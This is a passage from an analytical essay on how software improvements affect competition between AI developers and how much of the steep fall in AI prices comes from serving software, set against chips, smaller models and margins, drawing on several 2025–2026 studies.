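Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, while the performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level with the same budget. If everyone gets the same improvement, smaller developers can reproduce last year's models, but the largest developers still lead.

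A library release helps some developers less than others because they already had part of the improvement. Suppose a frontier developer's private kernels reach 50% utilization while a smaller company gets 34% from public software. A release that brings both to 54% makes the smaller company's training 59% faster and the frontier developer's only 8% faster. In this case, the access effect is much larger than the performance effect.

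Leading developers are probably often ahead in this way. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the kernels that train Gemini, and Meta built an agent to write its own kernels. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest investors can hire large teams of strong researchers and increasingly keep their advances private. Several also design their own chips. Google's compiler engineers can speed up training on TPUs without telling anyone, and new versions of Nvidia's cuDNN don't help models trained on those chips.

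Public releases still help leading developers when a chip is new, because no developer has had years to tune kernels for it, and the vendor's engineers know the hardware and often get it first. Developers who write their own attention kernels may still depend on the vendor for ordinary matrix multiplication and communication. Larger clusters also lose more time to communication, so a better NCCL can be worth more to a developer with 100,000 chips than to one with 100.

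Library releases probably help everyone early in a chip's life and narrow the gap later. Stronger evidence would require frontier developers to publish their utilization before and after such releases. Pilz and colleagues observe that by 2023 these companies had become reluctant to disclose even a model's architecture or how much compute they used.

Algorithmic progress seems to favor the leaders more. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest improvements help mainly at large scale, small developers have gained much less from them. At 10^16 training operations, the gain over ten years may have been only about 20-fold, or 1.35 times a year, and a 1.6-fold library speedup would equal a year and a half of that progress. This is an extreme case, since an H100 could do 10^16 operations in ten seconds at its peak. Most small companies train larger models, so their gains lie between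 this and the leaders'.

This dependence on scale also complicates the identity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that past algorithmic progress favored large runs. In the extreme case it considers, better algorithms improve a model only if the developer has enough compute to use them. Under that assumption, the factors no longer simply multiply. A utilization gain could help a developer in two ways, by providing more operations and by making better algorithms worth using. A developer without enough compute would gain little from an algorithmic breakthrough.

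### Software's share of falling AI prices

The price of a given result is the most comprehensive measure because it includes chips, utilization, algorithms and everything else a seller pays for. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching set scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives the same trend as a fall of 47% a quarter since 2023.

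Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of reaching a given score fell six times as fast as the price of computing. If they compare the two on a logarithmic scale, the price of computing fell by a factor of about 1.5 each year, and other causes account for the remaining factor of about 8.5. Those causes include better serving software, smaller models that reach the same score, and lower profit margins.

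A same-chip gain of 1.5 times in a year, like the H100's on Llama 2 70B, would account for about 16% of a 13-fold decline on a logarithmic scale. The GB300's gain of 1.86 times in six months would account for nearly half of the decline over those six months. But that was an unusually fast half-year for one model on one new chip, and sellers may not have passed the whole gain on to customers.

Software speedups alone do not explain the largest price drops. OpenAI's o3 reached 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, which Roodman and Bye calculate as a 725-fold drop. Even if serving software had become 2.77 times as fast over that period, a roughly 260-fold drop would remain unexplained. Much of that probably came from switching to a model that needs far less arithmetic.

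Prices fall fastest soon after a score is first reached, by 66% in the first quarter compared with 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Maturing software would produce the same pattern, because models gain most from new kernels soon after release. The price data alone can't separate the two explanations. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr asked how much of the decline came from investors covering AI companies' losses.

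Other estimates of the total vary widely. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted 21,024 posted prices for model quality and found that they fell 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, or roughly by half each year. What buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving math problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

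These studies measure different things, so they don't all contradict one another. Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu follows prices across the whole market. The choice of measure greatly affects how important software appears. The H100's 1.5-fold gain accounts for about 16% of a 13-fold annual decline, but more than half of a twofold one.
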